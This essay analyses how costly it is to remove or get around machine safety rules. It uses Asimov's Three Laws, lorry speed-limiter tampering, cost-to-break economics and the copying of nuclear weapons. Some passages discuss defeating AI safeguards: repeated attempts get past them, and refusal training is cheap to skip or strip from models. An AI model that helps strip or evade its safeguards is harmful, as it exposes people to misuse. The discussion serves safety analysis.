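# Removing the safety rules from a robot or AI: is it too costly to be done?

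## Safety rules for machines and the ways around them

Makers of robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems often build in rules meant to keep people safe. The most famous set of such rules comes from fiction. The American writer Isaac Asimov worked out the Three Laws of Robotics with the magazine editor John W. Campbell in 1940, and almost all the robots in his stories carry them inside a fictional device called the positronic brain. In order of priority, and slightly shortened, the Laws are:

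1. A robot may not hurt a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, except where that would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov's laws are ranked, so a robot must walk into a furnace if its owner orders it to, because obedience outranks self-protection. It must refuse an order to push a neighbour in, because the First Law, which forbids harming humans, outranks obedience. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as a thought experiment in engineering and noted that the First Law prevents a robot from being an accomplice to battery or murder.

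All of this holds only for robots that have the Laws. Even if one company builds a robot never to harm people, someone else might build one that will, or alter the company's own. In Asimov's fiction, this would be very hard because rebuilding the brain without the Laws would mean working out its basic theory again from scratch. The usual reply is the proverb "What man has done, man can aspire to do", which implies that a determined team could make a robot that obeys any order. Both are claims about how much work and money it would take, and one can check such claims, at least for real machines that people have copied, unlocked or modified.

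### Wrong rules and unwanted rules

A specification is a statement of what a system must and must not do, not the machinery that makes it comply. The Three Laws on paper are a specification. A safeguard is any part of a system or its surroundings meant to stop the system from doing harm, even if it is ordered to. The circuits that hold a robot to the First Law are a safeguard, and so is a locked gate around the robot.

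Sometimes a robot does harm by obeying a badly specified rule or order. Many of Asimov's plots depend on this. In one story that Clarke discusses, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injury, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. In another, a robot is told to pull a bar "firmly". Because it is far stronger than a person, it bends the bar and ruins an experiment. Better wording might have prevented both harms.

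Better wording does not help when a safety rule is already correct and someone does not want it. A person who wants a robot to commit murder wants one without the First Law, and the more precisely the Law is written, the more reason that person has to remove it.

Writers on AI safety make this distinction under other names: misalignment, when a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and misuse, when a person deliberately uses a system to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes separate defences for each. It relies first on closer oversight and better training to counter misalignment, and on security, access restrictions and monitoring to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. The 2026 international expert report on AI safety also separates malicious use from malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's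 *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Aligning AI and preventing its misuse may conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think some approaches could in principle avoid this. A machine that faithfully does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. Asimov's question about the cost of removing a rule arises only when somebody wants the rule gone, but a badly worded rule can cause harm without anyone rebuilding the robot's brain.

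### Four ways around a speed limiter

British law requires heavy lorries to have a speed limiter set to 90 km/h, or about 56 mph. The speed is the specification, and the limiter is the safeguard that enforces it. Hauliers have a reason to want a higher speed, since faster lorries deliver sooner, and they could get it in four ways.

Bypass means getting forbidden behaviour from a system without altering it. A lorry's speed limiter, for example, works mainly by controlling the fuel that reaches the engine, according to a proposed amendment to the United Nations rule on these devices, published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe. Gravity can speed up a lorry without any fuel, so a lorry rolling down a long hill can pass 56 mph even when its limiter is working properly.

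Removal means altering an existing system so that a safeguard no longer works. Weatherley (2000) reported in the trade magazine Commercial Motor that drivers could once disable a speed limiter by pulling a fuse, but that this had long since stopped working. The Traffic Commissioner for Scotland's *Decision for M&M Kerr Limited, transport manager and drivers* (2024) describes how, twenty years later, a fresh meat haulier's mechanic used software to reset the limiters on the whole fleet from 56 to 60 mph. The limiters still capped the vehicles' speed, but no longer at the level the law required.

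Redefinition is subtler. It leaves a rule in place but changes what its words cover. Weatherley reported that inspectors were also finding lorries with falsely calibrated tachographs, the instruments that record a lorry's speed and its driver's hours. Such a lorry travelled faster than its own instrument showed, so anyone who read the chart would conclude that the limiter was working. The rule still said 90, and somebody had changed what counted as 90. Paperwork offers another route. British rules exempt some lorries because of their design or because they have "a particular use", as the form DVSA's *Declare an HGV does not need a speed limiter* (2013) sets out, so an owner who lied about a lorry's use would be redefining the rule with a pen. (DVSA is the British agency that oversees vehicle testing.)

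Rebuilding means making a new system with the same abilities but without the safeguard. Here, that means a lorry with the same engine and load but no limiter. This would not be difficult for a lorry factory. Limiters became compulsory in Britain only in the early 1990s, and lorries carried freight well without them before that.

### When cost protects

A safeguard that someone could defeat may still do its job, if defeating it costs more than it is worth. Write C for what the work would cost a given team, p for the chance that the team is caught and punished, F for the size of the punishment in money, and V for what the result is worth to that team. A team that counts its money will stay away if

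C + p × F > V

and the safeguard protects by cost only if this holds for every team able to defeat it. The middle term, the expected penalty, goes back to a model of crime that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, built on that model to work out what a flaw in a computer system is worth to a thief.

The word "every" is easy to read past. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it. An average will not do, and neither will the cost to a typical attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends £100 million developing a household robot that will not hurt people. A version that obeys any order would be worth £1 million to whoever made it. Anyone who tries has a one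 in ten chance of a £2 million fine, so the expected penalty is £200,000. Three teams could do the job:

| Team | Cost of the work | Cost plus expected penalty | Worth of the result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers to robotics | £5,000,000 | £5,200,000 | £1,000,000 | Stay away |
| A rival electronics firm | £1,500,000 | £1,700,000 | £1,000,000 | Stay away |
| Former engineers of the company | £300,000 | £500,000 | £1,000,000 | Go ahead |

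The former engineers would come out £500,000 ahead by removing the robot's safety rules, even though the average bill is almost £2.5 million for something worth £1 million. The robot's safety depends on the capable opponent with the lowest cost, so making the work ten times harder for the newcomers and the rival firm wouldn't change the outcome. To deter the engineers, the company has to push their cost above £800,000 or raise the penalty.

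The cheapest team's costs decide whether removing the rules is too costly only if the result is worth the same to every team. An army that valued the robot at £50 million and feared no court would go ahead at the newcomers' price. Schechter and Smith make a similar point about terrorists, who gain from the damage itself even if they steal nothing, and probably believe they have less to lose if caught. Where teams differ in this way, the one to worry about is the one whose gain is largest after costs and penalties.

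Cost also depends on how many attempts attackers get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past AI models' safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. A safeguard that stops 93% of attempts can therefore give little protection when another attempt costs almost nothing.

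So far each team has borne the full cost of removing the rules. Now suppose that the former engineers publish their method, and that a stranger can follow it with £200 worth of parts. An owner might value an unrestricted robot at £5,000. Before publication, the cheapest known method cost £300,000, sixty times that value. Afterwards it costs £200, plus perhaps £50 to account for a one in a thousand chance of a £50,000 fine. If 10,000 owners do the same, the engineers' original £300,000 works out at £30 a robot. Schechter suggested that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, assuming the attacker cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

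Security specialists call this kind of failure a class break, because it defeats a whole class of systems at once. In *Class Breaks* (2017), the security specialist Bruce Schneier gives the example of door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock has to be picked separately. A flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let one skilled person make a card that opens every door of that design, then pass the method on to people with no skill. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper on illegal copying by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees, called such systems weak against "break-once, break everywhere" attacks. Its example was the scrambling system on DVDs. The code that defeated it spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools, but for most people the chance of punishment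 was close to zero.

Repair is the maker's main defence here, and Schechter and Smith worked out how much it helps. Suppose that a thief expects to gain g from each theft, after allowing for failures and fines, and that each theft carries a chance d of exposing the method, after which the maker repairs the flaw everywhere. The thief gets g from the first theft, then g again with probability 1 − d, and so on. With an unlimited supply of identical targets, these gains add up to g / d. At £1,000 a theft and a one in twenty chance of exposure, the method is worth £20,000. Doubling the chance of exposure halves that. If the maker cannot repair machines already sold, d falls towards zero, and only the number of targets limits what the method is worth.

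The Scottish lorries are a fair real-world test of whether removing safety rules is too costly. The firm bought its software in July 2020 to diagnose faults, and the Commissioner accepted that it did not have the limiters in mind at the time. Someone then told the mechanic that the software could also remove the limiters. The extra cost of removal was roughly the mechanic's time, and the whole fleet was done in about a month. Examiners did not routinely check limiters at roadside stops, so the risk of detection was not high, and the lorries ran too fast for about 15 months.

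The tampering ended because of the penalty side of the sum. The director told the inquiry that he had the limiters set back because the lorries kept getting stopped. The Commissioner later revoked the firm's licence, partly for the tampering and partly because the director had lied to investigators, and warned other operators that they were likely to lose theirs if they did the same. The warning was an attempt to raise F for everyone, because C had already fallen to almost nothing. It has not deterred everyone. IoTA's *Speeding lorry ends operator's involvement in industry* (2025), a news item from a British transport managers' institute, reports another revocation, after an examiner saw a lorry with a defective limiter doing an estimated 70 mph.

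### Relative cost and entangled safeguards

Relative cost is the cost of getting an unconstrained system divided by the cost of making the constrained one. It allows comparisons between projects of different sizes, such as a lorry, a robot and an AI model. The former engineers in the example spent £300,000 to unlock a robot that cost £100 million to develop, a relative cost of 0.003. The owners who followed them spent £200 each, a relative cost of 0.000002.

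These figures are so low because the company has already paid for the machine's abilities, and the people who remove a safeguard do not have to pay for them again. Suppose the company spent £95 million on making the robot see, walk and understand speech, and £5 million on the safeguard. If engineers can remove the safeguard without damaging those abilities, they pay only to find where it connects to the rest of the system and disconnect it. Removal would cost about the same even if the safeguard had cost £50 million to build, as long as the connection was easy to find.

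An entangled safeguard is one that can't be removed without damaging or destroying the system's abilities. Suppose removing the robot's safeguard also ruined its balance and its understanding of speech, and repairing these cost £38 million. The relative cost would rise from 0.003 to about 0.38. If removal destroyed all the robot's abilities, the engineers would have to pay for them all again, and the relative cost would be about 0.95. Asimov's claim about the positronic brain is that its safeguard is entangled in this way.

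Removing the speed limiter hardly affects what else the lorry can do. The meat haulier's fleet did the same work at 60 mph as at 56. But the British exemptions also cover lorries whose original design keeps them below the relevant speed. Some of these are slow because of low gearing, which also helps them pull heavy loads uphill. An owner who fits higher gears for speed gives up some of that pull.

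People have tried to create entanglement on purpose. Biddle and colleagues list, among the duties of a copy-protection system, preventing users from separating the rules from the payload, meaning the film or song itself. Encryption does this only while the film stays scrambled and is useless without the player that enforces the rules. The film itself doesn't depend on the rules, so once somebody unscrambles it, it plays as well as before, and every copy made from that version is free of them.

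A low relative cost does not mean that anyone will pay it, because one per cent of a £10 billion project is still £100 million, more than most people can afford. A rival with as much money as the original maker, and enough reason to spend it, can afford a relative cost of 1, so even a high relative cost does not guarantee safety.

Entanglement also hinders only some of the ways around a rule. It makes removal harder, and rebuilding too if nobody knows how to get the abilities without the safeguard. It may not hinder bypass or redefinition, which leave the machinery unchanged. In one of Asimov's novels, as Clarke notes, the characters realise that the Laws might be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". The people of the planet Solaria build robots that have all three Laws but recognise as human only those who speak with a Solarian accent. These robots can kill a foreigner without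 breaking the First Law.

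## Asimov's robot brain and the fifty years it would take to rebuild

In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), a detective novel set thousands of years in the future, Asimov explained why nobody makes robots without the Laws. Elijah Baley, a police detective, suspects a robot of murder. He asks Dr Gerrigel, a robot expert, why nobody can build a robot without the First Law and what is "so sacred" about it, which Gerrigel finds funny.

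Baley once visited a robot factory and saw its library of long films, each holding the mathematical analysis of a single type of brain. According to Gerrigel, designing a new type usually occupies the whole research staff of a medium-sized factory for up to a year, even if the changes are small. They can work that fast only because they start from a standard theory of the brain's circuits, which includes the Three Laws. Leaving the Laws out would require a new theory, and Gerrigel thinks it would take fifty years to develop one and build robots about as good as the current ones. (Some summaries of the book wrongly say a century.) He calls such a brain "non-Asenion", a private joke of Asimov's about a magazine that once misprinted his name as Asenion.

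The argument has five premises:

1. A new brain design takes a factory's research staff up to a year, even if little has changed.
2. They can do it in that time only because every design starts from the same basic theory.
3. The basic theory contains the Three Laws.
4. Developing a theory without the Laws, and robots as good as today's to go with it, would take fifty years.
5. Nobody would care to do that work.

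Baley disputes the claim that nobody would care to spend fifty years rebuilding the robot brain. People have been building robots for several thousand years, he says, and he asks whether nobody has had the time. Gerrigel admits that some people had, but says it isn't the sort of work anyone would want. Baley finds this hard to believe because "human curiosity will undertake anything."

A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose there is only a 5% chance in any century that some group does the work. The chance that nobody does it in thirty centuries is

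0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. Even at 1% a century, there is a 26% chance that somebody will have built a robot without the Laws by the end. Gerrigel's confidence makes sense only if almost every government, army and rich eccentric in all those years felt the same reluctance.

### What fifty years would protect against

Gerrigel estimates that the new theory would take fifty years, but he doesn't give a price. Suppose that the factory's research staff is 200 people. An ordinary redesign then takes up to 200 person-years, and the new theory takes 10,000. A criminal could not pay for that, but a government could. A government might also be able to pay for more staff to finish sooner. If the research divides into separate parts, five factories could finish in ten years. If each result depends on the one before, extra staff will not help much. Asimov doesn't specify which is true.

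A long delay stops some people who could afford a high price. A rich murderer who wants a robot without the safety laws this year can't have one, because the research would have had to start fifty years ago. Gerrigel's answer is therefore useful to a detective investigating a murder, but it is much less reassuring about a state that plans decades ahead.

It is also hard to say whether fifty years is long compared with the time it took to develop the original robots. If people spent 3,000 years bringing robots to their present standard, a second team that caught up in fifty would need less than 2% of that time. This comparison is crude, since robots may have hardly improved for most of those years. Fifty years looks longer when compared with the start of the fictional industry. In Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), a collection of the early stories, the company U.S. Robots starts up in 1982, and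 one of its scientists demonstrates a new kind of mobile robot about twenty years later. Gerrigel's programme would take two and a half times as long, although it would have to produce much better robots.

### Modified robots in Asimov's own stories

Asimov had already written about a company that removed part of the First Law because a customer asked. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), scientists at a military research station on an asteroid work near gamma radiation for periods too short to harm them. The station's robots keep rushing in to rescue them anyway, and the radiation destroys the robots' positronic brains. The manufacturer therefore supplies robots with a shorter First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being but doesn't require them to prevent harm.

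The shortened Law is weaker than it looks. Clarke explains that a robot like this could drop a heavy weight towards somebody, knowing it is fast enough to catch the weight in time. Letting go would not break the Law, because the robot could still prevent the injury. But once the weight is falling, nothing obliges the robot to catch it.

One of the scientists loses his temper and tells a modified robot to get lost. The robot takes this literally and hides among 62 others that look just like it. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's chief robot psychologist, interviews all of them without finding it, then puts herself in apparent danger to draw it out. The modified robot then tries to attack her, and her colleagues destroy it with gamma rays.

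This weakens Gerrigel's argument in two ways. The company removed half of the First Law without needing a new basic theory, and a military laboratory was willing to ask for it. But the modified robot also attacked Calvin, even though it was still supposed to be incapable of injuring people. The half that was removed seems to have been entangled mainly with the rest of the safeguard, since the robot could still think and work as well as before. A buyer who wanted a weapon might accept the weaker safeguard, or might worry that a robot with a sense of its own superiority would not stay obedient for long.

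Asimov's characters also make brains with no Laws, as long as the brains are simple. In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), they design robots that imitate simple animals and do not need the Laws. So only the more intelligent positronic brains depend on the Laws. That leaves a gap in the protection, because a machine can be dangerous without being clever, as a wasp can.

Redefining "human" does not require Gerrigel's fifty years. The Solarians of *Robots and Empire* (1985) did it to get robots that could kill anyone with a foreign accent. Clarke points out that a maker could also define humans by skin colour or height. In *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, the people of Sirius have bred themselves to be tall and alike. Without reprogramming a robot, one of them talks it into believing that a much shorter man is not human, and the robot almost kills the man.

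An army might prefer to narrow the definition of "human" rather than remove the First Law. It wants robots that will kill the enemy and protect its own soldiers, and a narrow definition allows both. A robot with no First Law would endanger everyone nearby.

In *Robots and Empire*, the robots decide that narrow definitions of "human" will lead to enormous destruction, and that they will count every member of *Homo sapiens* as human. One of them also puts the survival of humanity above the life of any individual, a rule that Asimov called the Zeroth Law. The robot Giskard acts on this rule, and his uncertainty about whether he has done the right thing destroys his brain. Reinterpreting the Laws is therefore dangerous for a robot in the novel, but the Solarians, as makers of robots, could easily change the definition without such harm to themselves.

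*The Naked Sun* (1957) describes a way to use robots for murder without changing them or the meaning of any word. A person orders one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk to the victim. The chemical is poison, but neither robot knows what it is helping to do. Baley, again the detective, complains that the makers have left some words out of the First Law, which really forbids only harm that the robot knows about. He also imagines a warship with a positronic brain and no crew. It might assume that other ships have no crews either, and destroy them without suspecting that it was killing people.

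The poisoned milk is a bypass, as defined earlier. Gerrigel's argument covers only removal and rebuilding, so even if all five of his premises are true, they don't rule out a robot with the Laws taking part in a murder.

### How the Laws became part of the foundations

Asimov wrote his first robot stories before he stated any of the Laws. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law first appeared in "Liar!" (May 1941), and all three first appeared together in "Runaround" (March 1942). In the early stories, the Laws are careful engineering that a company adds to its products. Asimov later made them part of the mathematics on which every robot brain depends.

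Asimov hinted at the later view in "Robbie", the first robot story, which he revised for *I, Robot*. In a passage Clarke quotes, a robot would stop working completely long before enough could go wrong to alter its First Law. This is a very strong form of entanglement, because anyone who tampered with the Law would destroy the robot.

The change also makes some sense within the fictional history, because Asimov's engineers mostly modify the Laws early on, when there is less existing work to redo. If the industry proved ten useful results about robot brains every year, and eight of them assumed the Laws, then someone who wanted to drop the Laws after ten years would have to prove again or replace 80 results. After five centuries the number would be 4,000, because more work would depend on the Laws, even though the Laws themselves would be no stronger.

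Clarke saw something similar in ordinary software. From about fifty years of experience maintaining programs, Clarke judged that repeatedly modifying an old program to do something new is at least ten times as hard as writing a new one to do the same thing. Clarke also expected that most of a machine's values would be implicit, with their effects scattered through the system, so nobody could simply swap out one part. Clarke worried about people with good intentions, because a future society might inherit robots with the values of the late twentieth century and be unable to change them.

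The same scattering would hinder someone who wanted to turn a robot into a murderer. But if starting again really is ten times cheaper than altering what exists, that person would do better to start again. For Gerrigel to be right, then, the Laws must run all through both a robot's brain and the theory that engineers would use to design another one.

Gerrigel never explains why the theory has to contain the Laws. He says that the industry has "standardized" the theory, which suggests that people chose it and might have chosen another. Replacing a standard can take a great deal of work even if the standard wasn't inevitable.

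### "What man has done, man can aspire to do"

The proverb is an answer to Gerrigel, and it too can be set out as an argument:

1. People once created the basic theory of robot brains, with no earlier theory to build on.
2. What people have done once, others can do again if they work hard enough.
3. Somebody will want a robot without the Laws.
4. So, sooner or later, somebody will make one.

It is easy to see why somebody will want a robot without the Laws. TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling conventions, gives the examples of a robot built to fight a war and a robot spy disguised as a human. The Laws would get in the way of both. Curiosity alone might also be enough. In *Caliban*, a novel by another writer published with Asimov's approval, a leading scientist builds an experimental robot that has no Laws, according to Publishers Weekly's review.

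Even an army has reasons to hesitate. Clarke retells "First to Serve", a 1954 story by Algis Budrys in which the US Department of Defense suppresses a project to build the perfect robot soldier. A robot with enough independence to fight well might rebel in peacetime, or refuse to carry out its commanders' foolish decisions.

Asimov thought the Laws were obvious because they describe any good tool, which should be safe to use, do its job and not fall apart. If he was right, ordinary customers would demand something like the Laws even if the mathematics did not require them. But his rule for tools protects only the user. A rifle with a good safety catch satisfies it without protecting the person being shot at.

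The main problem with the proverb is that it infers what people can do again from what they have already done, and nobody in Gerrigel's world has made an intelligent brain without the Laws. The brains made with the Laws show that it is possible to create a basic theory of robot brains, but not that a theory without the Laws is possible, let alone that it would take little time or effort to develop. Similarly, when climbers first reached the top of Everest in 1953 using bottled oxygen, they proved that people could climb the mountain, but not that they could do it without the bottles. Two climbers did so in 1978.

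One can put the missing part of the argument into a formula. Let s be the share of the original work that a second team can reuse. Let u be the cost of finding something else to do whatever the Laws did for the brain, as a fraction of the original cost. The relative cost of rebuilding is then

r = (1 − s) + u

If the second team can reuse 90% of the original work, and replacing the Laws takes 5% as much work as the original project, r is 0.15. If it can reuse only 10%, and replacing the Laws takes three times as much work as the original project, r is 3.9. The precedent is some guide to the first part of the formula, since the second team should not need more work than the first did to repeat what the first has already done. The history of nuclear weapons gives some evidence of how much of that work a second team can avoid. But we can't use the precedent to estimate u, the work of replacing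 the Laws.

So the Laws' role in the theory matters a great deal. If its founders included them because they wanted safe robots, and could have put in something else, then u is close to zero, and a second team should be able to build a lawless robot for no more than the first robots cost. But Lees (1977), in *An Esoteric Ethical Excursion*, an article for computer hobbyists, describes Asimov's brains as fundamentally unstable without the First Law. If that is right, the second team has to find another way to keep a brain stable, which nobody in the fiction has done and which could take five years or five hundred.

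Rebuilding the brain could also be impossible, although Gerrigel's estimate of fifty years implies that he thinks it could be done. The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian warned against such pessimism in his *Institutio Oratoria*. When critics objected that nobody had ever achieved the kind of learning he recommended, he replied that this did not prove that nobody could, and that all great achievements had taken time the first time.

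Gerrigel's view is therefore closer to the proverb than it seems. Under both, a determined team could build the robot. They differ on whether any team would be determined enough, and the proverb contains no information about that.

The proverb's defenders can also reply that the team may not need to do everything in Gerrigel's estimate. His fifty years end with robots "similar to modern models", and someone who only wants a weapon could stop much earlier. The team might not need a positronic brain either. In *Foundation's Fear*, an authorised novel by Gregory Benford, scientists develop simple programmable machines called tiktoks, which work more like real robots and do not have the Laws. Gerrigel's estimate covers only one way to build a lawless machine, and other ways may take less time.

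### Clarke on audits and bans

Clarke did not assume that cost would prevent people from building robots without the Laws. Outside fiction, a manufacturer would have to make sure that every robot had them. Someone would also have to prevent deliberate or accidental changes to how a robot applies the Laws, and detect any that got through. Clarke mentions trapdoors and Trojan horses, which are hidden code that lets an outsider in or makes a machine do something its owner does not expect.

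"Little Lost Robot" shows how hard it could be to detect a robot whose rules have been altered. Calvin knows that one of 63 robots in a room has a modified First Law, but she can't identify it by talking to them. An inspector would normally know less than she does. Clarke thought it impossible to design effective tests of whether complex military systems comply with such rules, because these systems have to work in hostile environments against an enemy. Armies are also among the most likely customers for a robot that kills, so military robots would most need such tests.

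In the short stories, the manufacturer leases its robots instead of selling them, so that it can withdraw each model within 25 years. Clarke saw this as a way to deal with old and faulty designs, and noted that leasing also makes it easier to decide who is responsible when a robot does harm. Leasing ought to discourage tampering too, since the customer has to return the robot.

Asimov's scheme requires every robot to be subject to the Laws at all times, so Clarke concluded that it would have to be illegal for people to make one that was not. If Gerrigel were right, the ban would be pointless, because nobody would want to do the work. The ban adds an expected penalty to the cost of the work, which could deter some companies. It would do little to stop a government that wanted such robots for its own army, because it could exempt itself.

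Clarke also drafted further laws for robots, including a "Meta-Law" under which a robot may not act unless its actions are subject to the Laws. To obey it, a robot would need a controller above all its other controls to watch for possible breaches and either report them or shut the robot down. Clarke suspected that this would strain the technology and the science behind it, and perhaps even logic. Somebody who knew how to remove the First Law might also be able to remove the controller. The Meta-Law would make removing the safety rules more expensive, but how much more would depend on how deeply the engineers had built it in.

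The "Procreation Law" forbids a robot to help design or make another robot that is not subject to the Laws. Clarke expected that robots would naturally help design and make other robots in a world that used a lot of them. Gerrigel's estimate of fifty years seems to assume human researchers, and a team that could use thousands of tireless robots might need less time. The Procreation Law would prevent this, at least for robots that understood what they were doing. But a team could get around the law with the same trick as the poisoned milk, dividing the research into small tasks so that no robot knew what it was helping to build.

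Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories disprove the idea they started from, and that nobody can reliably control robots by giving them a set of rules. This goes further than the evidence allows. Asimov was pleased that the Laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to keep giving him plots, and a writer who needs something to go wrong in every story will not give a fair picture of how often things go wrong. The stories are good evidence that rules can fail in particular ways, but not of how often real rules would fail or how much it would cost to remove them.

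### Real machines have no Laws at their base

In 1977, Lees wrote that every computer built so far had some form of Asimov's Second and Third Laws, though not always in that order. Computers followed commands and had some protection against damage, but Lees could not see how to include the First Law. The science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer wrote in *On Laws of Robotics* that there were already plenty of computers and robots, and that not one of them had even the beginnings of the Three Laws built in.

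Today's AI models are a better comparison because they can hold a conversation, as Asimov's robots can, but they don't fit Gerrigel's argument either. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge number of examples. Nothing in the mathematics of that process refers to harming people. The model's makers usually train it to refuse harmful requests later, after it has gained most of its abilities.

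The rest of the argument is also weak. A small team can often make a slightly different version of an existing model overnight, while Gerrigel's factory would need up to a year. The methods are also much less than fifty years old. The transformer, the design behind most language models, dates from 2017. Plenty of people want AI without the rules that others think it should have, and some of them are extremely rich, so it is wrong to assume that nobody would care to do the work.

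Gerrigel's engineers would need fifty years to make a brain without the First Law. With a language model, the extra work is in training it to refuse harmful requests. A rival that builds its own model from scratch and skips that training saves a little money.

A safeguard added late could still be hard to remove if a model's makers found a way to entangle it with the model's abilities by training the two together. Researchers have tried to do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and change.

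## Nuclear weapons: how much a second team saves

Nuclear weapons are a hard test of the proverb "What man has done, man can aspire to do", because the first ones took enormous amounts of money and work and the United States tried to keep the method secret. Other countries still soon made their own. Although they were copying a weapon rather than removing a safeguard, their experience helps to estimate s, the share of the original work that a second team can reuse.

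### The first bombs

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, took about three years. At its peak it employed 130,000 people, and by the end of the war it had spent $2.2 billion, according to the US Department of Energy. Workers left so often that its contractors hired more than 600,000 people in all. The project produced four bombs by the end of 1945, and Brookings, a research institute in Washington, puts their average cost at $5 billion in 1996 prices.

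Most of the money went on plants to make fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion. At Hanford, in Washington State, as many as 45,000 people helped build the reactors that made plutonium.

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how badly the physicists underestimated the remaining work. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

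The basic idea of the bomb had hardly changed in that time. The physicists had underestimated the engineering, and they also ran into unexpected problems. In 1944 they found that plutonium from the big reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied earlier. They had to abandon one of their designs, and Oppenheimer nearly resigned.

### Stolen plans and a published history

Soviet physicists first learned from a 1940 *New York Times* article how far American and German research had got, according to the Carnegie Corporation's summary (1995) of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. Spies soon supplied much more information. The most useful was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked at Los Alamos on the British team. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed diagram and description of the bomb the Americans were about to test.

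The Soviets had other spies besides Fuchs. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) identifies Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Russia's defence ministry has disclosed that one component of the first Soviet bomb followed specifications from another spy, George Koval (Fortune, 2023).

In 1945 the American government published some of the most valuable information in an official history of the project, known as the Smyth Report. It described in general terms the ways of producing fissile material, and revealed that the Americans had succeeded in making both plutonium and enriched uranium. The Americans had paid for several methods at once because they didn't know which would work. The Soviet Union could concentrate on plutonium and leave uranium for later.

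The two largest uranium plants at Oak Ridge cost about $990 million, or 45% of the $2.2 billion the United States spent. By a rough calculation, a second team that wanted only a plutonium bomb could therefore have saved almost half of that total without seeing any secret documents. It would have ended up with one kind of bomb instead of two, but that's enough for a country that only wants to have the bomb.

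The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, had received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945. His team was already working on a design of its own, but decided that copying the American one would be safer. Stalin gave the work enormous priority, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project.

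When Khariton asked for 70 people for the design centre, somebody asked him why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The scientists had little experience of mass production, so in 1948 the government brought in a senior mechanical engineer to run the engineering. Outside the design centre, the Soviet Union had to create an entire nuclear industry and train people to work in it. The finished bomb differed only slightly from the American one.

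The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union about two years. If so, it cut the time needed to copy the bomb by a third, from six years to four. Khariton thought the saving was much smaller, and said that Soviet scientists and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". Russians have argued bitterly about this since the 1990s, and neither side is disinterested, since Khariton had his colleagues' reputation to defend and Russia's officials have their spy service's to promote.

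Both accounts could be largely true. A team with a stolen plan can ignore most of the alternatives, which saves time, but it still has to check that the plan is right and learn to make every part. The plan also doesn't make a reactor cheaper to build. The total cost of the Soviet programme is hard to compare with that of the American one because the Soviet state set wages and prices.

### Britain, France and China

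The Soviet Union was not unusually slow. MacKenzie gives these dates for the first five countries to test a bomb:

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |

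Every country that followed the United States took longer to make an atomic bomb, which is evidence against the idea that a copy is quick just because someone else has made the original. The work wasn't necessarily harder for the later countries, since none of them was fighting a world war with the American economy behind it.

Britain's five years are the most surprising, because Britain had people as well as plans. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They were rather like the former engineers in the earlier robot example. When American law ended the collaboration in 1946, the scientists wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating all the work. But they had not worked on every part of the bomb, and often knew what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it.

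A 1944 plan allowed for fewer than 400 staff at Britain's atomic research establishment. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them were working on weapons. The British also had to change the design, partly because they did not think it safe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon. But some of the delay had nothing to do with skill. Other parts of the government were reluctant to release staff, and Britain had less money to spend on fissile material.

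France and China do not seem to have copied anyone's design. Soviet advisers helped with other parts of China's programme, but the Chinese remembered the weapons designers among them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The French effort employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those who made plutonium, and three times as many two years later. The Chinese effort involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium.

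The hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that needs an atomic bomb to set it off, followed a different pattern. Three of the four later countries went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie suggests that doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb was possible had helped to delay the Americans, and nobody had those doubts once the Americans had succeeded.

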